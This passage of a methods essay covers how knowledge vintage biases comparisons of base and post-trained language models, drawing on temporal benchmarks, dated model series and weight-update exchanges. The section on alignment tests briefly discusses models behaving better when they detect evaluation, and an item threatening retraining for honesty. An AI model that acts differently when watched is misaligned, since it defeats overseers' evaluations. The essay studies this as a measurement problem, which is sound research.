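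Labels can also be computed instead of requested from a model. *StaleBench* (2026) uses the dates that Wikidata, a public database, gives for when each fact was valid, so neither a person nor a model has to judge. From 5,839 facts, it kept the 892 that had exactly one value in each year and changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. Those changes are too early for the vintages in the example, but the same procedure would work on later years.

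Some datasets also keep the old answers. *Carpe Diem* (2023) introduced EvolvingQA, which has separate sets of unchanged, new and edited facts. According to *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, EvolvingQA scores the outdated answer to each edited question as well as the updated one. Having both answers would help a lot with the problem of old models. If the older post-trained model says that NATO has 30 members, its answer is wrong under the current key but right under a key from September 2020. Scoring the older pair against a key from its own time shows how much post-training helped on facts the pair could have known. The method doesn't work for new facts, because they have no old answer.

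Both sets should also use the same question format. *ViAdminShift* describes an earlier test, evolveQA, on which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering freely.

### Why a stated cutoff is a poor guide

Even if every fact is dated correctly, researchers still need to know the latest date covered by each source in a model's training text, which a stated cutoff does not show.

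*Dated Data* measured this for two sources. The researchers collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages as they stood each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They gave each model the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped extreme perplexity values, and averaged the rest by month. They took the month with the lowest average, whose wording the model predicts best, as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They also collected 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. News articles accumulate and are rarely rewritten, so a rise in perplexity indicates the cutoff for this source.

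As expected, Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile, an open text collection, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy, and their perplexity on news rose in early 2020. RedPajama was trained on web text up to January 2023 and a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from around mid-2019. The model with the later stated cutoff therefore best matched the older text, so anyone who used Pythia as the older model and RedPajama as the recent one could have had the order wrong for Wikipedia.

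The researchers traced the mismatch to outdated pages in web crawls and to near-duplicates. A crawl from 2023 can include copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, and more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were from before 2023. Deduplication filters miss pages that differ only in small details such as footnote numbering, so many old versions remain alongside a single new one. The Pile avoided this by including its Wikipedia copy three times. When Pythia's developers removed the repeats for another version of the model, that version had an earlier effective cutoff.

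Perplexity is a limited measure of vintage because it reflects the wording of a whole passage. A model may have its lowest perplexity on the 2019 wording of an article and still have learned a fact that editors added in 2022. Questions about dated facts test for such knowledge more directly. *FutureBench* (2026) groups its 3,629 questions by the date of the event and asks each model every question without supporting text. *FinCutBench* (2026) uses monthly questions about finance. It estimates the date from a drop in accuracy over consecutive months, then resamples the questions to check how much the estimate moves.

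If a researcher calls a question time-sensitive because the recent model got it right and the older one got it wrong, the way the time-sensitive set was chosen guarantees that it will show an effect of model vintage, as happened with the selection of terms in *NewTerm*. It would be better to base the split on models outside the comparison or on separate questions about the same period.

### Models with more than one cutoff

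*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week, to look for cutoffs in models' knowledge. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports, and the team removed those that an outdated model could answer. For instance, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the holiday falls on the same date every year. The language model that drafted the questions also scored each reply from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer. An algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for points where the average changed abruptly.

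Some models had one clear break. xAI's Grok-4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024, which matches the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had its break in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Asking a model for its own cutoff was even less reliable, since gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021.

Other models had two or more partial cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its refusal rate rose from 29% to 47% and then to 95% over the same periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs may come from separate phases of training, such as a first round of pretraining that ended in early 2023 and a later one with less text.

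However, some of the breaks in their results may come from the questions rather than from the models' training. At least a dozen models, from nine developers, have their first break in February 2023, and it would be odd for so many companies to have ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may become harder at that point, or cover less widely reported stories. The strongest models show no break there, which is evidence against this explanation, but strong models might also be the least affected by harder questions. Testing a model trained on no news after 2022 could help settle this, because any drop in its ability to guess the answers would have to come from the questions.

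Partial cutoffs are a problem for the comparison whatever their cause. The benchmark models that illustrate them are all assistants, so their scores can't be used to tell whether the later facts came from pretraining or post-training. If they came from post-training, the pair's gain includes new knowledge as well as better use of old knowledge. Refusals are also a problem, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. Testing the base model on the same questions would help with both problems. For the time-sensitive set, the safest facts are probably those that changed soon after the older pair's vintage, since the recent pair's sources have had the most time to include the changes.

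### When time-invariant tasks leak

A model's vintage can affect its score even on questions whose answers never change. Once someone posts a test online, later web crawls may pick up its questions and answers, so a recent model may have seen them in training while an older one could not have. That gives the recent model an advantage even on arithmetic problems. Its measured gain from post-training will be too small if the base model already recalls the answers, and too large if the model needs post-training to bring them out.

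*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to detect this from dates alone. The benchmark has 23,777 riddles, ciphers and other puzzles posted on a puzzle website between 2014 and 2026. The researchers tested nine models on a sample of 255 puzzles and compared accuracy by posting date. They paid special attention to 56 puzzles from May and June 2026, after the stated cutoffs of six models.

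All nine models did worse on those 56 puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The drop ranged from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. The models may have memorised older puzzles, or the recent puzzles may be harder, particularly for weaker models. Sharma and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two explanations.

Some details do not fit a simple memorisation explanation. Before the cutoff, accuracy did not fall steadily with the date of posting, and six of the nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on older ones. The standard error of each drop is about 8 points, and only the three largest drops are more than twice that. Two of these are for Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose training data run to June 2026 according to their developers, so the recent puzzles were not clearly new to them. Only Claude Sonnet 5's drop of 18 points is both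 large enough and at the right time to suggest exposure.

An older model could help separate the explanations. Neither a 2020 model nor its post-trained version can have seen puzzles from 2021 to 2024, so a difference between either model's scores on those puzzles and on earlier ones reflects difficulty or exposure to the earlier ones. If a recent model showed no such difference, exposure to the later puzzles might explain why. But this assumes that harder puzzles lower the older and recent models' scores by the same amount, which brings back the problem of scale. Writing new questions, or generating arithmetic problems with new numbers, is an easier way to avoid the issue.

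### Old facts in new text

Another possible failure involves old facts that people still write about. A 2024 corpus can contain most of a 2020 corpus, plus four more years of pages that mention the boiling point of water or the capital of Australia. A recent model's training data may therefore repeat an old fact more often and in more phrasings, which could make the model more likely to recall it.

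This claim rests mostly on reasoning. *Dated Data* supports one step by showing that old pages keep reappearing in new crawls, but it did not test whether this repetition improved a model's answers about old facts. LLMLagBench shows no simple trend in this direction. Claude 3 Opus averaged 1.52 on events up to its first break in April 2023, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023. This comparison doesn't rule out an effect of coverage, because the models differ in other ways and refusals lowered the newer one's score. Series of models trained to fixed dates are better for detecting drift on supposedly timeless benchmarks. A researcher can also avoid the problem by supplying the necessary facts in a passage and asking questions about it.

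### Alignment tests and recent concepts

A task can also have a fixed answer but depend on recent concepts. FreshQA classes the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, 175 billion parameters, as a never-changing fact. But OpenAI only announced GPT-3 in May 2020, so a model with a vintage of September 2020 may have read very little about it. The team behind the 1930 model filtered out anachronistic questions for the same reason, although a ninety-year gap makes them much easier to spot.

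Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, are especially prone to looking time-invariant when they aren't. For example, a test item might tell a model that it is an AI assistant, that an AI laboratory is evaluating it, and that the laboratory will retrain it if it answers honestly. The desired behaviour is honesty, whatever the year. But a model with a 2020 vintage learned from text written before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed, in which chatbots were mostly customer-service tools, voice assistants or fictional characters. The base model might continue the item as a science-fiction story, and its score would then depend on how robots behave in stories.

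The *Alignment Pretraining* experiments support the idea that text about AI matters, and the amount and content of such text on the web changed a great deal between 2020 and 2024. The further claim that this change makes old and recent models respond differently to particular alignment tests is still only an argument.

If it is right, the error could go in either direction. Suppose a test measures how often a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is evaluating it, so that a low score is good. The older pair scores 2% before and after post-training, while the recent pair goes from 5% to 20%. D is 15 points, and a reader might conclude that post-training has made recent models more deceptive. But the older model may have scored 2% because it had no clear idea of what an AI evaluation is, in which case its good score is little evidence of alignment. On other tests the older pair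 might gain more, because the older model learns what an AI assistant is from the example dialogues in post-training, while the recent base model already knows.

One could check for this by writing a second version of each item using concepts that both models know. For example, an item about an AI under evaluation could become one about an office clerk who learns that an inspector is listening. If both pairs respond alike to the clerk but differently to the AI, a missing concept is a plausible reason. The check is limited because a model that describes an honest clerk may still not act honestly in its own role, and rewording alone can change scores, as it did for the 1913 models. Where the pretraining text is public, counting mentions of terms such as "AI assistant" or "red-teaming" would also help. Until someone has done such checks, it seems better to treat alignment tests that mention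 AI as time-sensitive, even when the desired answer never changes.

### Time-invariant tasks as negative controls

The time-invariant set serves as what epidemiologists call a negative control, an outcome that the treatment should not affect. A researcher studying whether a flu vaccine prevents flu might check whether vaccinated people also break fewer bones. The vaccine cannot protect bones, so fewer fractures would mean that the two groups differ in some other way, perhaps in their general health. Counting cups on shelves is like counting broken bones in that study, and a larger gain on it for the recent pair would suggest a difference in, for example, the recipe or practice on test formats.

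Using a control to detect bias requires weaker assumptions than using it to correct for bias. If D on a valid control differs from zero by more than sampling error, some bias exists. Subtracting that D also requires the equal-bias assumption of the triple difference. A D of zero is weaker evidence against bias than it may seem, because a recipe can improve answers to factual questions without improving a control task such as cup-counting.

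For a correction, the control questions should therefore resemble the time-sensitive ones as closely as possible. *ViAdminShift* is a good example, because its controls are administrative units that the Vietnamese reform left unchanged, so questions about changed and unchanged units can have the same subject and form. *ViAdminShift* contrasts this with ChroKnow-Bench, which samples its unchanged facts independently of the changed ones. Even close controls can fail, because reports about the reform may well have mentioned the unchanged units too, which would give a recent model more text about them.

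Using several kinds of control task can reveal more than using just one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 1 point on newly generated arithmetic, 2 points on questions about a supplied passage and 8 points on old quiz questions from the web. A recipe that improved everything would probably have raised all three. The larger D on the quiz questions suggests leaked answers, wider coverage of old facts or a recipe that is better at recall. Newly written questions about the same old facts would remove the leaked answers. If D stayed at 8, coverage and recall would remain as explanations, and giving both base models the same recipe would help separate them.

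## Model series trained to fixed dates

A research group that trains its own models can vary the cutoff date while keeping the architecture, size and amount of training the same. A gap between two such models is a much better estimate of the effect of knowledge vintage than a gap between two companies' releases. Most groups that build these series want to test forecasting methods on past years with a model that wasn't trained on later data. A few have also released post-trained versions, which makes at least part of the difference-in-differences comparison possible.

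### Training years crossed with test years

The first studies of this kind varied the date of the data used for fine-tuning, meaning further training on labelled examples of a single task. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, tested OpenAI's GPT-2 on eight tasks with dated examples, such as guessing a US politician's party from a tweet or a restaurant's rating from a review. They divided each task's training examples into periods of roughly equal size, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each period, and compared the copies on the same test sets. Keeping the test set fixed matters because one year's tweets may be harder to classify than another's.

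Their summary measure is the average number of points a model loses for each year between its training examples and the test. For each test period, they compare every copy with the one fine-tuned on that period, fit a straight line to the differences, and average the slopes. The loss was 7.72 points a year for party affiliation, 5.46 for identifying which newspaper published an article, and only 0.26 for restaurant reviews. Some of the loss on party affiliation comes from the changing balance of parties in the data rather than from changes in language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020, so a classifier fitted to 2015 data is biased toward predicting Republican when tested on 2020 tweets.

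Luu and colleagues also continued GPT-2's pretraining on unlabelled text from either the earliest or the latest period before fine-tuning it. On tweets from 2020, copies fine-tuned on labelled examples from 2015 scored 47.5 after extra pretraining on 2015 text and 50.8 after extra pretraining on 2020 text. Copies fine-tuned on 2020 examples scored 76.9 and 78.3. Newer pretraining text raised scores by 3.3 points when the labelled examples were old and 1.4 when they were current, while newer labelled examples raised scores by almost 30.

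In a task about technical terms in computer-science abstracts, the date of the extra pretraining text hardly mattered. Copies fine-tuned on the oldest abstracts and tested on the newest scored 57.2 with no extra pretraining, 66.4 with extra text from before 2000, and 66.8 with extra text from 2010 to 2016. The gain seems to have come from adding scientific text, whatever its age. But the extra text was added after general pretraining, so these results are weak evidence about a model pretrained entirely on old text.

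For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on versions of C4, a collection of web text, that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model separately on each year's examples from five of the same tasks, then tested every resulting model on every test year. A year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.84 points for a year between the fine-tuning examples and the test.

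At that rate, the gap of four and a quarter years between vintages of September 2020 and December 2024 would lower scores by less than 2 points. But these tasks involve classifying or summarising a supplied text, and the loss should be larger on questions about dated facts. It may also depend on model size, since the same experiment with 20-million-parameter models found an average loss of only 0.08 points a year, with no reliable link to the pretraining date.

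The four versions of C4 differed in more than date. The newer web text was more varied and scored lower on an automatic measure of quality, and Longpre and colleagues found in separate experiments that removing low-quality text improves most results. Quality alone does not explain the results across test years, because it would have put one version ahead in every year. Models instead lost points on tests from either side of their own date, and the 2022 model did worse on Obama-era material than earlier models did. The loss was steeper when the test was newer than the pretraining text, as happens when an old model is evaluated on a recent test.

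Fine-tuning did not remove all of this loss, since the 0.41 points remained even in models fine-tuned on the full set of examples from the right year. It may have removed some, but the study evaluated models only after fine-tuning, so it can't separate the starting gap from a difference in gains. For example, fine-tuning would have recovered most of a starting loss of 3 points a year, but none of a starting loss of 0.41. The additive model also predicts that a gap will remain, so the remaining gap isn't evidence that old base models benefit less from post-training.

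### Twelve vintages of one small model

Yan and colleagues' twelve DatedGPT models, with cutoff years from 2013 to 2024, have scores from both stages. The researchers dated web pages by when a crawler collected them, so the 2015 model could learn from a page written in the 1990s but not from one collected in 2016. For post-training, they used the same method for every model, building about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs per year from that year's pages. A modern language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the pairs using only words from the source page and a fixed list of connecting words. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule.

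The table below compares the oldest and newest vintages. The paper gives two slightly different sets of scores for the post-trained models, one in an appendix and one in the main text. The before-and-after scores come from the appendix, and the last two columns give the difference-in-differences, D, calculated from each set.

| Test | 2013: base → post-trained | 2024: base → post-trained | D, appendix scores | D, main-text scores |
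|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 48.8 → 47.6 | 54.6 → 53.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| IFEval (obeying instructions) | 17.6 → 34.2 | 12.8 → 35.3 | +5.9 | +5.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 67.2 → 48.8 | 71.6 → 52.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 34.6 → 33.6 | 40.2 → 34.7 | −4.5 | −3.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 69.8 → 66.4 | 71.3 → 70.5 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 21.9 → 25.1 | 24.4 → 28.6 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
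| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.1 → 25.3 | 25.8 → 24.3 | −1.7 | −0.1 |

HellaSwag comes close to the additive case. The 2024 model leads by almost 6 points both before and after post-training, which lowers both models' scores by a little over a point. D is −0.2, so post-training barely changed the newer model's lead, whatever its cause.

That lead is unexpected, because plausible continuations of everyday scenes should not depend on the year. The base models' scores rose fairly steadily with vintage, and about half of the rise had happened by the 2018 model, which scored 51.8. HellaSwag came out in 2019, so leaked test items can't explain the first half of the rise, though some of the web pages behind the items may have been online earlier. Scores can therefore drift with vintage even on a test that seems unrelated to date. Subtracting the base scores removes the drift here, but a researcher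 who compared only post-trained models would have mistaken it for a difference in post-training.

IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. Most of its D of +5.9 comes from the base models, because the 2024 one started 4.8 points below the 2013 one. The two post-trained models are only 1.1 points apart. Base scores across the twelve vintages vary between 10.9 and 19.8 with no clear trend, so the D is weak evidence that a fresher base model benefits more from post-training.

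The base models were prompted with five worked examples and the post-trained models with none, which could account for the whole difference. Yan and colleagues ran five comparison models with and without worked examples. The examples lowered the IFEval score of TinyLlama from 14.8 to 3.1 and that of SmolLM from 15.5 to 4.6, but changed the other three scores by less than a point. If the examples hurt the 2024 base model more than the 2013 one, the 2024 model's measured gain is too large. On ARC-Easy, the missing examples could explain the large drop at both vintages, so D is trustworthy only if the examples helped both base models equally.

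Partial treatment should have had the opposite effect on the IFEval result, by making the newest base models better at following instructions before post-training. The 2023 and 2024 base models scored 13.9 and 12.8, below most earlier vintages. This evidence against partial treatment is weak, both because of the prompts and because the pages came from FineWeb-Edu, which was selected for educational content and may have left out much of the assistant text.

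The remaining rows add little. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and near that level neither a gain nor the lack of one means much. The sign of D for TruthfulQA depends on which set of scores one uses. A triple difference also can't be computed without a split by kind of task.

Yan and colleagues also applied their instruction data to two other base models with 2024 cutoffs. On IFEval, ChronoGPT scored 21.6 and PIT, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 30.1, compared with 35.3 for their own DatedGPT. Scores therefore varied by almost 14 points across three base models with the same cutoff year and the same kind of post-training, but by only 1.1 points across eleven years of vintage within DatedGPT. Comparing an old model from one developer with a new model from another is likely to introduce similar differences, which could easily exceed the effect of vintage.

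### Headlines with and without hindsight

A second experiment on the same series avoids the mismatch in prompts. Yan and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the same instruction, to classify a news headline as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They used 61,290 daily sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 and estimated how well the labels predicted the next day's return. In the rolling version, each model labelled headlines from the year after its cutoff. In the other version, the model with the 2024 cutoff labelled all the headlines.

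The older models here lack hindsight, but they aren't stale in the usual sense, because each is at most about a year behind the news it labels. The 2024 model may have learned from its training text how a company fared after the headline, and D measures whether post-training brings out more of that knowledge.

| | Base | Post-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive strength, rolling vintages | 4.9 | 28.3 | 23.4 |
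| Predictive strength, 2024 vintage | 5.9 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Sharpe ratio, rolling vintages | 0.78 | 3.20 | 2.42 |
| Sharpe ratio, 2024 vintage | 1.27 | 3.65 | 2.38 |

Predictive strength is the change in the next day's return, in hundredths of a percentage point, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the labels. The Sharpe ratio is the average return of a portfolio built from the labels, relative to how much that return varies.

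D is +3.7 on the first measure and −0.04 on the second. The first figure may be noise, because the reported t-statistics imply a standard error of about 2 for each of the four numbers used to calculate it. Post-training multiplied predictive strength by 5.8 for the rolling vintages and by 5.6 for the 2024 vintage. We would expect similar ratios if post-training makes a fixed share of a model's knowledge usable, as in the expressed-knowledge model, but the base figures are too close to zero for the ratios to be reliable.

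PIT's results show that D reveals little about the quality of post-training. Its base versions predicted returns well, but its own post-training cut predictive strength from 29.6 to 5.9 for the rolling vintages and from 32.7 to 9.7 for the 2024 vintage. D is +0.7, close to zero, as expected if post-training damaged both equally. DatedGPT's post-training helped a great deal, yet its D is only 3 points higher than PIT's.

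The paper also tests for hindsight directly by measuring how much the 2024 model's labels add to a prediction that already uses the rolling model's labels. They add 7.7 for DatedGPT's base models and 26.4 for its post-trained ones, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a premium from having information about the future. Post-training may have made hindsight easier to use, but two models that mislabel different headlines will predict better together than either does alone, even if neither has information about the future. Training a second rolling model from a different random start and measuring how much its labels add would show how much of the 26.4 comes from combining two models. For PIT, the premium fell from 40.1 before post-training to 12.2 after it.

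### One set of instructions for every vintage

Researchers can train every model in a series on one set of instruction data that contains nothing from after the oldest model's cutoff, instead of writing new data for each year. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* for ChronoGPT, a series with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They had GPT-4.1 check three public collections of instructions and answers for anything that appeared, or first became important, after 1999, and kept only the examples it judged free of such references with the highest confidence. This left about 425,000 examples, and they trained every model in the series on all of them.

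This removes one source of bias, because a difference between two vintages can't come from their recipes. To check the models for knowledge from after their cutoffs, He and colleagues asked each one to complete sentences about US presidents and major events. The models got 143 of 163 items from before their cutoffs right, and none from after.

In the test of presidents, newer models also did worse on an old fact. When prompted for the president who took office after the 2008 election, the vintages from 2010 to 2014 produced "Barack Obama", but every vintage from 2015 to 2024 produced "George W." This is only one prompt, but it shows that more years of text about a fact don't guarantee that a model will produce it.

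The main results are win rates on AlpacaEval, a collection of user requests for which an automatic judge compares two models' answers. Against a small chat model from the Qwen series, the 1999 vintage won 12.59% of comparisons, the 2005 vintage 13.19%, the 2010 vintage 16.21% and the 2024 vintage 16.79%. He and colleagues credit the rise to more recent training data. Later vintages also trained on more text, though, and some of the requests may assume modern knowledge, so either could also help explain the rise. *A Language Model from 1913* screened the 805 AlpacaEval requests for ones that a purely historical model could answer, and only 376 remained. A similar screen for a 1999 model would presumably remove far fewer, but the same problem applies.

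The win rates cover only post-trained models, so we can't tell whether the 4.2-point gap between the first and last vintages existed before post-training. D is zero if the base models already had the same gap, and 4.2 points if they were equally poor at answering requests.

Shared instruction data may also create a bias. In an earlier study of the ChronoGPT base models, the model trained up to the year before each prediction predicted share prices better than the average vintage. After post-training, its advantage was smaller. He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training every vintage on language from a single past era dilutes what is distinctive about each one. If so, sharing old instruction data would make the recent pair more like the older pair, and D would be too small.

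There are reasons to doubt the explanation. GPT-4.1 screened the examples for subject matter, but their language isn't from the 1990s. GPT-3 produced tens of thousands of them, and most of the others come from Tulu 3, an instruction collection from 2024. So if the data pulled the models towards any era's style, it was probably that of recent assistants. The two studies also used different prediction methods. The earlier one used the models' internal representations of the news, while the newer one asked the models for a written answer. One could separate these explanations by post-training a single vintage on two equally large sets, one screened and one from the vintage's own year, and repeating the prediction with both methods.

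Screening can also change what a recipe teaches. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), the source of the PIT series, lists the size of its post-training collections before and after removing examples that mention later events. The filter removed about 11% of examples overall, including about 15% from the two instruction-following collections but less than 1% from the two mathematics collections. If a researcher filters only the older pair's data this way, the older pair gets less practice than the recent pair at following instructions but almost as much at mathematics. The recent pair's advantage would then differ between kinds of task, which would bias the triple difference.

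The PIT series was trained on web text in chronological order, apparently in one long run, so a model with a later cutoff has also had more training. DatedGPT avoids this problem by training a separate model from scratch for each year.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Talkie, the 1930 model from Levine and colleagues, extends the gap in vintage to about ninety years. Its training data was 260 billion tokens of old text, including books, newspapers, patents and court reports. Removing anachronistic questions closed only about half of the performance gap between talkie and its modern twin. The two models score similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, so most of the remaining gap presumably reflects differences in knowledge.

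The team suspects that text-recognition errors and a different mix of subjects contribute to the gap. Simple automatic cleaning raised performance from 30% to about 70% of the level achieved with human transcriptions. Recognition errors would probably harm grammar and arithmetic too, so the difference in subjects explains a gap concentrated in knowledge somewhat better. Old-fashioned phrasing seems to matter less for this model than for others. When *A Language Model from 1913* rewrote HellaSwag items in an older style, the 1930 model's score rose only from 51.2 to 52.3, a statistically insignificant change.

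Post-training took three stages. Levine and colleagues first built instructions and answers from old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Next, the model answered new requests, and further training favoured the answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. During this stage, Sonnet's average rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the model trained on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

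Post-training had a large effect on recall. *A Language Model from 1913* described historical events to several models and asked what each event was and when it happened. The strict score required the right year and some correct information beyond the description. The 1930 base model scored 2.9% on 719 events from before its cutoff, and its post-trained version scored 34.5%. Both scored 0.0% on 1,025 later events.

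This is the pattern of the NATO example on a larger scale. Post-training added almost 32 points on events the base model could have learned about and nothing on later ones. The comparison is limited because the earlier and later events aren't matched for fame or difficulty, and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, selected the events and graded the answers. No modern pair was given the same test, so we can calculate the older pair's gain but not D.

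The post-training recipe also affected the score. The 1913 model, which has 7.24 billion parameters, scored 0.9% on events before its cutoff. Post-training on about 288,000 examples raised this to 6.2%, while post-training on 1,030 examples raised it only to 3.6%. On a looser score that ignored the year, both recipes reached about 20%.

### Three of four cells

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, comes closer to a full comparison. It has 866 questions about English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930, and nearly all of the correct answers come from texts of the time. The team tested the 1930 base model, its post-trained version and the modern twin. The test reverses the usual direction of staleness, because the old model has the right knowledge for it.

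The models were scored in two ways. In likelihood scoring, a model gets credit if it gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In free generation, the model writes its own answer and another model judges it.

| Model | Knowledge, likelihood (%) | Period passages, likelihood (%) | Knowledge, free answer | Period passages, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 base | 44.0 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
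| 1930 post-trained | 25.1 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 32.9 |
| Modern twin, base | 34.1 | 13.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Modern twin, post-trained | No such model | No such model | No such model | No such model |

On knowledge questions, the 1930 base model leads its twin by about 10 points in likelihood scoring. Post-training then lowers its score by 19 points, to 9 points below the twin without post-training. In free generation, post-training adds 2 points on knowledge and 20 on writing passages in a period style. Whether post-training raises or lowers the 1930 model's knowledge score therefore depends on the scoring method. One possible reason is that post-training preserved the facts but changed which phrasings the model assigns high probability, so the reference answers no longer match them.

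The choice of judges may have inflated the gain in free generation. Underwood and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge simple questions and Claude Sonnet 5 to judge harder ones, but the 1930 model's post-training had rewarded answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. The model may have learned to match the judges' preferences as well as to perform the task better. The researchers say they would need a different judge to evaluate Anthropic's own models, and the same caution seems reasonable for a model trained on Claude's preferences. Human readers confirmed the general direction of the scores for period passages, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

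The *Chronologic* results show no general shift towards modern style after post-training with modern judges. A separate classifier estimated the date of each answer from its language. By this measure, the base model's answers were about 30 years too recent for the date in the question, and the post-trained model's were only about 13 years too recent. Post-training probably helped the model follow the instruction about the date. A second classifier, trained to tell authentic historical text from machine imitations, gave the two versions almost the same score. However, Levine and colleagues think that this kind of training inevitably makes a model sound somewhat more modern, and a smaller version of talkie began to answer in bulleted lists after it.

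Other historical projects have similar gaps. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on Polish text from before 1918, only continue text. The researchers compared them with modern base models and deliberately left out post-trained ones, whose results would have mixed the effects of alignment and period. On unseen period text, the historical models needed 1.15 to 1.33 bits per byte, while the two modern models needed 1.57 and 2.13, so training on old text gave a clear advantage at the base stage.

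Levine's team could fill the missing cell by putting the modern twin through the same three stages of post-training. Both models would then have the same post-training, but it suits the 1930 model better. Answers drawn from etiquette manuals and old encyclopedias are close to what that model has already learned, while for the twin their style is unfamiliar and their facts are outdated. The twin might gain less for that reason alone. Post-training a second copy of the twin on equivalent modern reference works would roughly measure how much this mismatch matters.

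## Experiments that exchange post-training between model versions

Putting talkie's modern twin through the same three stages would give two base models the same post-training, which is almost never the case for released model pairs. If two base models are closely related, researchers can approximate this without any training. Post-training slightly changes each of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can subtract the base model's weights from the post-trained model's to get these changes, called the update, and add them to another base model of the same shape. If post-training raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the corresponding weight in the other base model is 0.48, the update raises it to 0.51.

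Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, exchanged updates between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Meta's Llama. They wanted to save developers from repeating post-training for every new base model. Their hypothesis was that similar post-training moves the weights of both versions in about the same way:

post-trained(3.0) − base(3.0) ≈ post-trained(3.1) − base(3.1)

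A researcher who exchanges updates in both directions gets all four combinations of two base models and two recipes, and can compare the base models while holding the recipe fixed.

### The Llama exchange on mathematics

The clearest results are for MATH, a time-invariant task made up of competition-level mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

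| Base model | No update | With the 3.0 update | With the 3.1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

Each base model combined with its own update is the assistant Meta released. The older pair gained 11.5 points and the newer pair 31.0, so the difference-in-differences is 19.5 points. Someone with only the released pairs might conclude that post-training helps the newer base model far more than the older one.

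The exchanged models rule this out. The 3.0 update added 11.5 points to the older base model and 10.6 to the newer one, while the 3.1 update added 27.4 and 31.0. With the update held fixed, D is −0.9 or +3.6 points, so nearly all of the 19.5 comes from Meta's better recipe for 3.1. The bias from unequal recipes is several times larger here than anything the base models contribute.

The same scores divide the 21.5-point gap between the two released assistants into three parts:

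- recipe: 44.7 − 28.8 = 15.9 points, from giving the older base model the newer update
- base model: 29.9 − 28.8 = 1.1 points, from giving the newer base model the older update
- interaction: 21.5 − 15.9 − 1.1 = 4.5 points, which appear only when the newer base model and the newer update come together

This split starts from the older assistant. Starting from the newer one would assign 20.4 points to the recipe and 5.6 to the base model, because each part would then include the interaction.

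The 4.5-point interaction equals the combined score of the two released assistants minus that of the two exchanged models (79.1 − 74.6). It would be positive if every update worked best on the base model it came from, so it does not by itself show that a better base model gains more from a better recipe.

Further results from Lin and colleagues fit that simpler explanation. Ai2 built its Tülu 3 and 3.1 assistants on the Llama 3.1 base model, and Lin's team added four updates from different stages of that work to Llama 3.0. All four raised MATH scores by 1.8 to 3.8 points more on Llama 3.1, where they originated, than on Llama 3.0. The only update that originated on Llama 3.0 did slightly better on that model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the four Tülu updates build on one another and only one update came from Llama 3.0.

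The result here also depends on the choice of scale. The 3.1 update multiplied the older base model's score by 2.58 and the newer one's by 2.61, so the 3.6-point difference almost disappears when the gains are expressed as ratios, as the expressed-knowledge model predicts.

### Other tests divide differently

On IFEval, the released assistants are only 3.9 points apart. Both updates brought the older base model to 76.6. The older update brought the newer base model to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's own assistant built on that model.

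| Test | Gap between assistants | Recipe | Base model | Interaction | D from released pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.5 | 15.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 19.5 |
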